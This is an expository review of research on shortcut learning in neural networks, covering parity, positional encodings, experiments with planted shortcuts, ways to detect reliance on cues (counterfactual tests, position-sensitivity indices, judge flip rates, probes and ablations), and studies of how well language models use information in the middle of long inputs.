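A network can also learn a rule that is correct for every kind of input it was trained on but wrong or undefined for other kinds. An early example is parity, the task of telling whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A simple procedure reads the sequence from left to right and flips its answer at each 1. For 100 digits, this takes 100 consecutive steps, many more than a typical transformer has layers.

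Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can use a single layer to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of ones by counting them. Attention with equal weights gives the average of the digits, and multiplying that by the length gives the number of ones. If the average of 100 digits is 0.53, there are 53 ones. The feed-forward network then converts the count into "odd" or "even". But the answer changes each time the count goes up by one, so a standard feed-forward network has to learn it separately for each count.

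In the best of 20 runs, shallow transformers trained on 100-digit sequences learned the task almost perfectly. Each training digit was equally likely to be a zero or a one, so about 998 in 1,000 sequences contained between 35 and 65 ones, and a sequence with 80 ones would almost never appear. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, accuracy fell, with errors concentrated at unusual counts. Accuracy also fell on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which read one digit at a time, remained perfect in both tests, as did transformers that wrote down the running answer after each digit and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens.

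The network fails because it has learned to convert only familiar counts into parity. Averaging is not the mistake, since parity depends on every digit. Liu and colleagues call any solution a "shortcut" if it needs far fewer layers than the task has steps, even if it is always correct. They argue that such a solution can become a shortcut in the usual sense when a network learns it only partially.

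Position can cause the same kind of failure. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy a sequence with a shift, so that each output was the token three places earlier. The training sequences had at most 16 tokens. On sequences of 48, a transformer with rotary encoding was still 100% accurate, while one with learned absolute encoding fell to 37%. A model that answered correctly at the 16 familiar positions and guessed at the other 32 would score about the same.

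With rotary encoding, the rule transfers because the effect of position depends only on the distance between tokens, so being three places back has the same effect at position 40 as at position 10. Learned absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. Positions beyond the 16th never occur in training, so their vectors keep their random initial values or, with weight decay, shrink towards zero.

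In this case training provided no information about the later positions, so the model didn't settle on a simple rule over a better one. Adjusting the position vectors after training didn't help, but Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained with random position numbers from a larger range could handle longer inputs. Fixed sine and cosine encodings are also absolute, but they are defined at every position and tend to fail more gradually.

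Relative encoding alone isn't enough either. In a one-layer network that had to copy the token just before the last one, accuracy with rotary encoding fell to 83% at length 48 because attention to the correct token became diluted. ALiBi, a decay mask, reached about 97% accuracy on that task but only 11% to 13% when the target was one place further back, because it always gives the nearest token the largest positional score.

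Singh and colleagues also removed softmax from a network with rotary encoding. The network was 96% accurate at the training lengths but only 7% accurate at length 48, while the same design with softmax scored 100%. Many weight settings fit the distances in short sequences, and without softmax, training found one that worked only for those distances.

More training can make this problem worse. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on inputs of about 2,000 tokens and repeatedly tested them on inputs two to four times as long. With weight decay, performance on the longer inputs peaked between about 12,000 and 28,000 training steps and then deteriorated. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps and the best score on the RULER tasks was 55% higher, but that score had fallen by almost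 half by the end of training. Dropout, which randomly sets some values inside the network to zero during training, greatly reduced the deterioration. These results show that training can move a network towards a rule that fits only the training lengths, as well as away from one.

### When a stronger shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang found a case where having more anti-shortcut examples helped networks less in leaving a shortcut. Their networks read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to tell whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to the largest number in one version of the task and the first number in the other.

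The list (3, 8, 14, 5, 7) sums to 37, which is odd. Its first number is also odd, so the first-number shortcut gives the right answer, but its largest number is even, so the largest-number shortcut gives the wrong one. Chou and Hoang varied the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the shortcut was right. At a share of 0.5, the shortcut is no better than guessing.

They trained small transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads for 15,000 passes through the data, with 30 runs per setting. A run counted as generalising if it ever got all 2,048 examples right in a test set containing only anti-shortcut examples. The table shows the percentage of runs that generalised at each share.

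| Network | Largest number: 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | First number: 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 7 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 67 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 | 0 | 67 | 77 |

A more reliable shortcut made two-layer networks more likely to succeed in both versions. At a share of 0.9, most one-layer networks failed. Those that failed got almost every shortcut-consistent example right and almost every anti-shortcut example wrong, and stayed that way until the end of training.

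Two-layer networks usually began in the same way. In the successful runs, accuracy on anti-shortcut examples then rose from near zero to 100%, while accuracy on the other examples stayed high. The rise began after a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data.

The attention weights changed too. The intended rule needs every number, and attending to only one is the shortcut. In the largest-number version at a share of 0.9, one-layer networks with one head finished with about 99% of their attention on the largest number. Two-layer networks with two heads put 22% there in runs that had generalised and 62% in the others. Equal attention to five numbers would give each 20%, so the networks that generalised had come close to averaging.

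The one-layer results in the table call for some caution. At a share of 0.5, the two versions have practically the same training data, because each shortcut agrees with the sum in about half of random lists. Yet one-layer networks with one head generalised in 33% of runs in one version and 3% in the other. Something other than the shortcut, such as the particular sample of training lists, probably affected the 33% figure, and may partly explain the fall from 33% to 0%. The results for two-layer networks are more consistent.

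The definition of success is also broad, because it includes runs that later lost the intended rule. When Chou and Hoang used stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs generalised in the largest-number version at a share of 0.9, but only six kept the intended rule, while the other 15 soon went back to something close to the shortcut.

Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with three possible answers, using the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. An uninformative shortcut is then right a third of the time. With the first-number shortcut, two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none when it was right 33% of the time, and in 90% when it was right 50% of the time. A shortcut that was right less often than chance therefore helped about as much as one that was right more often than chance.

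A second layer helped in fewer settings. With three answers and the largest-number shortcut, two-layer networks reached at most 27%, while one-layer networks with one head reached 50%. In an easier version of the original task, with numbers from 0 to 10, all ten runs of the two-layer, two-head network generalised even at a share of 0.5.

### Does the shortcut's success drive the change?

Chou and Hoang suggest that the network has to learn the shortcut thoroughly before it can move past it, which they call *shortcut saturation*. Once the network gets the shortcut-consistent examples right with high confidence, those examples produce little training signal, while the anti-shortcut examples still produce a lot. This pushes a network with enough capacity towards the intended rule. In a one-layer network, the two rules compete for the same weights, whereas a second layer leaves room for both.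 With balanced data, the shortcut never succeeds, so the process can't begin.

In support of this account, Chou and Hoang measured the training signal, or gradient, from each group of examples separately. At a share of 0.9, the average signal from anti-shortcut examples was about 9 to 27 times as strong as that from the others. But this ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network stuck on the shortcut should show it too.

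Suppose a network uses only the shortcut and gives its answer a probability of 0.9, which is the best it can do with that feature. On a shortcut-consistent example, the push towards the right answer is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. On an anti-shortcut example it is 0.9, nine times as strong. But there are nine times as many shortcut-consistent examples, so the two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions with equal total strength (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), and the network stays where it is. More generally, if r is the share of shortcut-consistent examples and g_c and g_a are the average gradients of the two groups, training stops when

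$$r\,g_c + (1-r)\,g_a = 0$$

The gradients then point in opposite directions, and g_a is r/(1 − r) times as long as g_c. Chou and Hoang measured this ratio in one-layer, one-head networks on the largest-number version, and their results match the formula closely. At shares of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the formula gives 1, 2.3 and 9, and they measured 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8. None of these networks generalised at a share of 0.9.

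The two-layer networks had higher average ratios, 16.8 with two heads and 26.7 with one, although a few extreme runs raised the second average. These measurements come from the end of training, when many of the networks had already switched to the intended rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that the switch further reduced the signal from shortcut-consistent examples, so the higher ratios may be a result of the switch rather than its cause.

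Both groups of examples push towards the intended rule, so their contributions add up. By the same arithmetic, the average push at a share of 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for balanced data and a network that is still guessing. In this simplified picture, unbalanced data give a weaker push towards the intended rule, so a stronger overall signal can't explain why they helped.

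Another possibility is that learning the shortcut helps a network learn the full rule. To use the shortcut, the network has to learn to tell whether a single number is odd or even, which it also needs to do to work out whether the sum is odd. In balanced data, the network has to find the whole rule at once. No partial rule improves its accuracy, because knowing four of the five numbers in a random list doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd.

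Some of Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this idea. In their two-layer, two-head networks, the shortcut was strongest at a share of 0.9. There, the correlation between the attention heads' output and whether a number was odd or even was 0.80, out of a possible 0.87. At a share of 0.5 it was only 0.29. The idea would also explain the results with three answers, because a first number that usually gives the wrong answer is informative too.

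The evidence for either explanation is correlational. Chou and Hoang changed the data and the size of the network, but they didn't change the gradients during training to see whether the outcome changed. Their other measurements don't show which explanation is right either. At a share of 0.9, the gradients of the two groups stopped opposing each other in successful runs and mostly kept opposing each other in failed ones. But with balanced data they also stopped opposing each other in 28 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs, and none of those generalised. Teaching networks to recognise odd numbers first and then training them on balanced data could help separate the explanations. If the shortcut helps by teaching networks to recognise odd numbers, these networks should generalise more often even though they never learned the shortcut.

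The results are also a poor guide to balancing real training data. Chou and Hoang did not test methods that balance groups of examples to reduce shortcuts. Such methods would move the share towards 0.5, the worst setting for most of these two-layer networks. In their task, balancing removes the only easy clue and leaves a rule that is unusually hard to learn piece by piece. Natural text usually contains many other clues to the right answer, so a model trained on balanced text would still have partial rules to build on. Some of those could help it learn the intended rule, as the shortcut may have done here, and others could delay that learning, as the overall count did in the Markov chains.

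## How can one tell that a model relies on a shortcut?

Chou and Hoang knew which shortcut to look for because they had planted it in the training data. When a model is trained on ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which cues it has learned, and researchers can't identify them from a high test score. Changing the input can show that a cue affects the answer. Researchers can also study the model's internal activations, and altering these can show which parts of the model carry the effect. A third method is to test the model on another dataset, but a failure there shows only that something the model learned doesn't generalise.

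### Changing the cue or the meaning

A behavioural test compares a model's answers to related inputs. The researcher can change the suspected cue while keeping the right answer the same, or change the right answer while keeping the cue the same. A model that follows the intended rule keeps its answer in the first test and changes it in the second, while a model that follows the cue does the opposite.

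The starred list (2, 5\*, 8) allows both tests. Reordering it to (5\*, 2, 8) leaves the right answer at 5, but "take the second item" now gives 2. Moving only the star, to (2\*, 5, 8), changes the right answer to 2, while "take the second item" still gives 5. "Take the mean" gives 5 for all three lists, so it passes the first test but fails the second. A model that passes one test may therefore still rely on a different shortcut.

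HANS, the test set by McCoy and colleagues, keeps the cue (word overlap) but changes the meaning. The table shows the expected accuracy of four kinds of model on a two-way test like this, where the shortcut fails on half of the examples.

| What the model does | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 50% |
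| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the shortcut half the time, the intended rule otherwise | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Follows the intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a two-choice test where the shortcut gives the right answer half the time, a model that follows the shortcut gets about the same overall score as one that guesses. Accuracy on the examples where the shortcut fails distinguishes them, because the model that follows the shortcut gets nearly all of these wrong, which is very unlikely to happen by guessing. A score of 50% on these examples could come from guessing or from using the shortcut on some examples and the intended rule on others, so the score on the remaining examples is needed to tell which.

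### Measuring sensitivity to position

To test for position bias, researchers place the same kind of evidence at different points in the input. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% when the evidence is at the start, 50% in the middle and 95% at the end. Its average accuracy is 80%, the same as a model that scores 80% at all three positions.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, introduced the *Position Sensitivity Index* (PSI) to show the difference. If s is the list of scores at the different positions, then

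$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min(s)}{\max(s)}$$

The index of unevenness that Yu and colleagues used is 1 − 50/95 = 0.47 for the first model and 0 for the second.

The index doesn't show which position a model favours. On one collection of web texts, the retrievers voyage-3-large and NV-Embed-v2 had almost identical indices, at 0.101 and 0.102. But voyage-3-large scored higher when the evidence was at the beginning (92.8 out of 100, against 83.4 at the end), while NV-Embed-v2 scored higher when it was at the end (86.0, against 77.2 at the beginning).

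A model that scores 10% everywhere also has an index of 0, so Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting average performance as well. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) instead combines the index with the harmonic mean of the scores, which gives low scores more weight. The harmonic mean is 73% for the model with scores of 95%, 50% and 95%, and 80% for the model with equal scores.

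Because the index uses only the highest and lowest scores, random variation also raises it. If a model's true accuracy is 80% at every position and each position has 100 questions, chance alone produces an index of about 0.08 with three positions and 0.17 with 20. A small difference between two models may therefore be due to chance.

### Separating position from length

Evidence can appear late only in a long text, so a model that handles long texts badly can seem to have a position bias. One test by Zeng and colleagues groups questions by where the answer starts in a passage. The last group contains answers that start after the first 500 characters, so all its passages are longer than 500 characters, while the first group includes much shorter ones.

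Their later benchmark, *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares positions only among documents of similar length. It sorts documents of up to 2,048 tokens into four length groups and divides each document into 20 positions. To check that a query depends on the marked evidence, Zeng and colleagues removed that evidence from the document and kept the query only if the document then became less relevant to it.

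Across ten retrievers, the average index rose from 0.18 for the shortest documents to 0.41 for the longest. The models did worse on long documents for different reasons. The score of inf-retriever-v1 fell from 74.7 to 54.7 out of 100, but its index rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, so it lost accuracy at all positions. The score of NV-Embed-v2 fell from 70.5 to 16.3 and its index rose from 0.19 to 0.81, so its performance also became much more dependent on position.

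*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lower a model's accuracy even when the model can retrieve the relevant evidence and the added material isn't distracting.

Cutting every text to the same length isn't a safe solution, because the cut may remove the evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises cutting the middle of a long input, a practice defended on the grounds that models use the middle poorly. If the answer is in the middle, the shortened text no longer contains it.

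### Counting flips

Language models often judge which of two responses is better, for instance when developers compare chatbots. Researchers can test such a judge for position bias by showing it each pair in both orders.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of responses, each in both orders. It chooses the same response both times in 70 pairs, the first slot both times in 20 and the second slot both times in 10. Its choice of response changes in the last two groups, so the flip rate is (20 + 10)/100 = 30%. The net preference for the first slot is (20 − 10)/100, or 10 percentage points.

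Counting single judgements gives the same net preference. The 70 consistent pairs contribute 70 choices of each slot, and the 30 inconsistent pairs contribute 40 of the first slot and 20 of the second. The judge therefore chose the first slot in 110 of 200 judgements (55%) and the second in 90 (45%). If it had favoured each slot in 15 of the inconsistent pairs, the net preference would be zero but the flip rate would still be 30%. A judge can therefore choose both slots equally often and still be sensitive to order.

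The flip rate also limits accuracy. If one response is better and the judge's choice flips, exactly one of its two judgements is right. So even if the judge in the example is right on all 70 consistent pairs, only 85% of its judgements are right.

A judge that chose at random would have a flip rate of about 50%, so a flip doesn't by itself show an effect of order. The simplest check is to run the judge again with the responses in the same order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this with 100 pairs and four small judges, using settings that remove random choice. Repeating the order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

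Flip rates from different studies may not be comparable if some judges can declare a tie. A judge might choose the first response in one order and declare a tie in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts such cases separately from flips and from ties in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, the flip rates of its four judges ranged from 24% to 53%.

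### What does failure on another dataset show?

A large drop in accuracy on another dataset suggests that the model relied on accidental regularities in its training data, which the other dataset may lack. But two datasets usually differ in many ways, and the drop doesn't show which difference caused it.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) tested this with fake news in Urdu and English and with sarcasm in English. In the Urdu training collection, Ax-to-Grind, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from this collection. F1 combines the share of a category's articles that a model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category, and the score here is the average over both categories.

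Haroon then tested the model on Notri-Fact, a collection in which both kinds of article averaged 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, and its accuracy was 50.1%. (The paper gives an F1 of 0.005, but this matches the F1 for real articles alone. The reported counts imply an average of about 0.34 over both categories, which is close to what a model would get by always answering "fake".)

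Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in subject. Politics dominates the vocabulary of Ax-to-Grind, while sport and film are prominent in Notri-Fact. Notri-Fact texts also join the headline to the article. Any of these differences could have led the model to label the new articles as fake.

To control for length, Haroon cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to at most 50 words and trained a new model on them. Its F1 on held-out articles from the same collection was 0.922, almost as high as before, so the shortened articles still contained enough cues to classify them well. This result doesn't show whether the original model used length, because a model can rely on a cue that it doesn't need. The cut also left some differences in length, since many real articles were already shorter than 50 words.

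Haroon tested the shortened articles only within Ax-to-Grind. A more informative test would apply the new model to Notri-Fact articles cut to the same length. If it did much better than the original model, that would support the length explanation.

The English results show that a similar failure can occur without a large length difference. In the ISOT collection, fake articles averaged 429 words and real ones 395. A model trained on ISOT classified held-out ISOT articles perfectly but was only 50.1% accurate on another collection, WELFake. All the real articles in ISOT came from the news agency Reuters, so the model may have learned to recognise Reuters' style. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies were also perfect on ISOT, which suggests that the collection contains clues that are very easy to detect.

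Models trained on more balanced data sometimes transferred better. A model trained on Notri-Fact reached an F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind. Another, trained to detect sarcasm in forum posts, reached 0.642 on tweets, compared with 0.688 for a model trained on tweets. The paper reports that transfer from tweets to forum posts collapsed, but it also reports that a technical error prevented that experiment, so the result isn't usable.

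### Finding cues and checking that a model uses them

Most behavioural tests require someone to suspect a cue first. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step for text classifiers and then test whether a classifier uses each suspected cue.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiment, a language model read examples from MultiNLI without the labels and proposed 625 patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It wrote each one as a short program that can check any sentence pair, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". After faulty programs were corrected and similar ones merged, 172 remained. The researchers looked for patterns linked to a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten.

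A pattern can be linked to a label in the training data without a particular model relying on that link. For each pattern, the method therefore examines training examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. For example, a model that uses negation as a sign of contradiction should often answer "contradiction" on examples that contain negation, even when the correct label is something else.

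Patterns that pass this check are tested with an intervention, in which GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a cue the classifier uses if the rewriting reliably lowers the probability of the associated answer.

This test confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns and that RoBERTa, a related model, used six. Removing any of three kinds of word overlap lowered the probability of "the second sentence follows" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

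The pattern with the strongest link to a label failed the test for both models. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of contradiction were about ten times as high. But this pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, and removing it still lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points. It may therefore have failed because there was too little data, rather than because the models don't rely on it.

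The method found no shortcuts in two BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Words such as "awful" and "superb" were strongly linked to the labels, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed the intervention test. Removing a pattern while keeping the sentiment changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average. The check was small, with one training run per dataset.

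### When the edit changes more than the cue

An intervention is informative only if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. In a check of 100 edits accepted by *UNMASK*, 94 met this condition. In the worst case, each of the other six lowered the probability from 1 to 0, which would reduce the average by 6 points. Faulty edits therefore can't explain the effect of word overlap, but they could explain most of the smallest confirmed effects, which were about 7 points.

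An edit that keeps the right answer can still change more than the pattern it is meant to remove. For example, removing the overlap pattern "the sentences share more than two words" can mean rewriting much of a sentence. The new wording may be less common or harder to understand, which could also make the classifier less confident. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold everything else fixed. They also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern.

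Removing a cue from a text also changes its wording. Comparing that edit with one that changes as many words but keeps the cue would help separate the two effects. The effect of position is easier to isolate because swapping two complete responses doesn't change their wording.

The method also misses shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple program, such as a subtle difference in style or topic.

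### Predicting flips from inside the model

Behavioural tests don't show how a cue affects a model's answer. One way to examine its internals is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Shaik and colleagues used probes to predict whether a judge's choice between two responses would flip when their order was swapped. They showed the judge the responses in one order and recorded its activations just before it gave its verdict. They used the second order only to establish which choices had flipped. The study covered 534 pairs and four judges, three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

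The measure of a probe's success was the chance that it rates a randomly chosen pair that flips higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. On pairs not seen in training, the results ranged from 0.621 for Llama to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B.

Part of this could come from knowing which slot the judge chose. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, suppose that in the first order, the consistently chosen response is in the first slot in 35 of the 70 consistent pairs. The judge then chooses the first slot 55 times in that order, and 20 of those choices flip (36%). It chooses the second slot 45 times, and 10 of those choices flip (22%).

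Shaik and colleagues compared the probes with a predictor that used the judge's choice, its stated confidence, the scores for the two verdicts and the lengths of the responses. The probes scored 0.062 to 0.113 higher than this predictor, and 0.108 to 0.126 higher among pairs with the same first choice. Without further training, the probes also worked on 1,802 pairs from another benchmark, MT-Bench, scoring 0.685 to 0.853.

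The activations therefore contain information about flips that the simpler predictor misses. This information may partly reflect how difficult a pair is, since a judge is more likely to flip when it can't tell which response is better. Shaik and colleagues don't claim that the judge uses this information. A reliable probe could reduce the number of pairs that need a second judgement, but they didn't test this, and the probe would require access to the model's activations.

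### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to be deceptive when answering whether factual statements were "true" or "false", and split its activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each matched the probe and by how strongly the answer responded to small changes in it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

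Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller (12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own). The probe's own features had some effect on the answers, but how closely a feature matched the probe was a poor guide to the size of its effect.

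A probe can itself learn a shortcut. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict which response people preferred, using a test set in which the worse response looks better on the surface. The probes were right 84.6% of the time, but always choosing the shorter response was right 79.9% of the time. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The probes had therefore found some information beyond these cues, though much less than the 84.6% suggests.

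To find out what causes a judge's position bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off individual attention heads in 41 judges. Switching off the most influential heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that these heads affect the bias.

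Estimating a component's importance without switching it off was less reliable. A common method measures how much each component directly adds to the final answer, but its ranking correlated only weakly (0.31) with the ranking from switching components off. The method doesn't count indirect effects, which pass through later parts of the model and made up most of the total effect.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between something that can influence a judge model's verdict and something the model normally uses to reach it. An intervention can put a model into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, so its effect may not reflect how the model usually works. Removing a bias doesn't guarantee better judgements either. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of the activations that carried the preference for longer responses, that preference disappeared, but the judge models agreed with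 people no more often than before.

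## How well do models use information in the middle of a long input?

Language models often answer less accurately when the information they need is in the middle of a long input. How much accuracy drops varies greatly between models and depends on the surrounding text. In tests from May 2026, some models lost no accuracy when the information was in the middle of about 64,000 tokens of worked maths problems, while others lost more than 80 percentage points. When an input is close to a model's maximum length, the model can instead be least accurate with information at the beginning.

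### The 2023 experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave the models each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system had ranked the others as relevant to the question. They moved the answer passage to different positions and compared the scores.

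Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it received only the answer passage and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

In a second task, models had to find a random key in a list of up to 300 key–value pairs and return its value. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the key was in the middle. Putting the request both before and after the list made performance almost perfect. Under a causal mask, the model can use only the first copy to look for the key as it processes the list. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions.

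The curve resembles the pattern of influence in untrained transformers, but influence isn't accuracy, and later studies of accuracy found other shapes.

### When the input fills the context window

Some later studies found no weakness in the middle. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suspected that results differed between studies because the inputs filled different shares of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model accepts. They tested Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, whose windows range from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a short story at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's window.

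Each story came with two true-or-false questions. For example, a story might include the facts that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which is one of the stated facts. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two facts.

Veseli and colleagues measured the loss in the middle as

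$$(a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{middle}}) + (a_{\text{last}} - a_{\text{middle}})$$

where each a is the accuracy at that position. They set the measure to zero unless both differences were positive. If the three accuracies are 90%, 70% and 90%, the loss is 40 points. If accuracy at the beginning then falls to 70%, the measure drops to zero, although the middle is no better than before.

Averaged over the models, the loss of accuracy for information in the middle was largest when the input filled about a quarter of the context window for reasoning and 38% for retrieval. It shrank sharply once the input filled more than half the window, mainly because accuracy for information at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. When the window was nearly full, models therefore did better the closer the information was to the end.

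*HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-input tests, had found similar signs. It placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Most models favoured content near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the beginning, although Llama 3 and 3.2 tended to favour the beginning.

Much of the effect of position on reasoning seems to come from models failing to find the information. When the models in Veseli and colleagues' study answered the retrieval question correctly, they got the matching reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, compared with 35% to 52% when they got the retrieval question wrong. Position also made much less difference to reasoning when retrieval had succeeded. This is a correlation, but the stories within each dataset were about equally complex, so easier stories probably don't explain all of it.

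### Moving a maths problem through filler text

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models on a harder task. They put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler, with 50 problems per setting. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or prose from Wikipedia and the news. The models came from Alibaba (Qwen), Xiaomi (MiMo), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek and Moonshot (Kimi).

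When the problem came at the end, every model solved at least 82% of the problems in every setting. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle. Asterisks mark the four newer releases.

| Model | Solved filler, 8K | 32K | 64K | Unsolved filler, 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | about −54 | −90 | −88 |
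| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −76 | −20 | −94 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro* | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 | −44 | −54 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −26 | −30 | −48 |
| GLM-5.1* | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro* | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −54 | −42 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6* | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |

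With only 50 problems per setting, chance could produce many of the smaller differences, but not the largest ones.

Among solved problems, the newer releases from Xiaomi and Zhipu lost much less than their older ones. The older DeepSeek and Kimi models had little room to improve. Among unsolved problems, all four newer models still lost between 16 and 56 points, and GLM-5.1 lost more than GLM-4.7-FlashX at every length. Three of the newer models reasoned before answering and GLM-5.1 did not, but this made no clear difference to the losses.

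Surrounding the target with ordinary prose did much less harm. Among the five older models, no score changed by more than 4 points at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points and GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14, though the GLM drop could be chance. The other three stayed within 4 points. Most of these models therefore did worse on targets in the middle mainly when the surrounding text was other maths problems.

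The wrong answers suggest that the models sometimes failed because they answered a filler problem instead of the target. When the target was in the middle, 76% of the older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. In the 8,000-token test with solved filler, all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers matched the answer to the last filler problem, so the model had apparently responded to whatever problem came last.

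The test therefore partly measures whether a model can tell which problem it is supposed to solve. One would expect the question to come at the end, but a position in the middle of a list of unsolved problems doesn't mark a problem as the one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the result better than sensitivity to position. They also compared only the middle with the end, so their results could reflect either a weakness in the middle or a general preference for late content.

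### Repeating the task

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the target problem, using the filler that had lowered each model's score the most. At 8,000 tokens, adding a copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their score when the problem appeared only at the end. This confirms that the models could still solve the problem, but it is weak evidence about why they failed when it was in the middle, because the added copy was in the best position.

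A second copy in the middle raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, although neither copy was at the end. Perhaps the repetition helped these models identify which problem mattered. It barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which went from 68% to 72%, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 4%.

In longer inputs, adding a copy at the end was not always enough. With 64,000 tokens of solved filler, the copy brought MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 within 2 points of their scores with the original at the end, but Qwen2.5-7B was still 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX was 12 points short.

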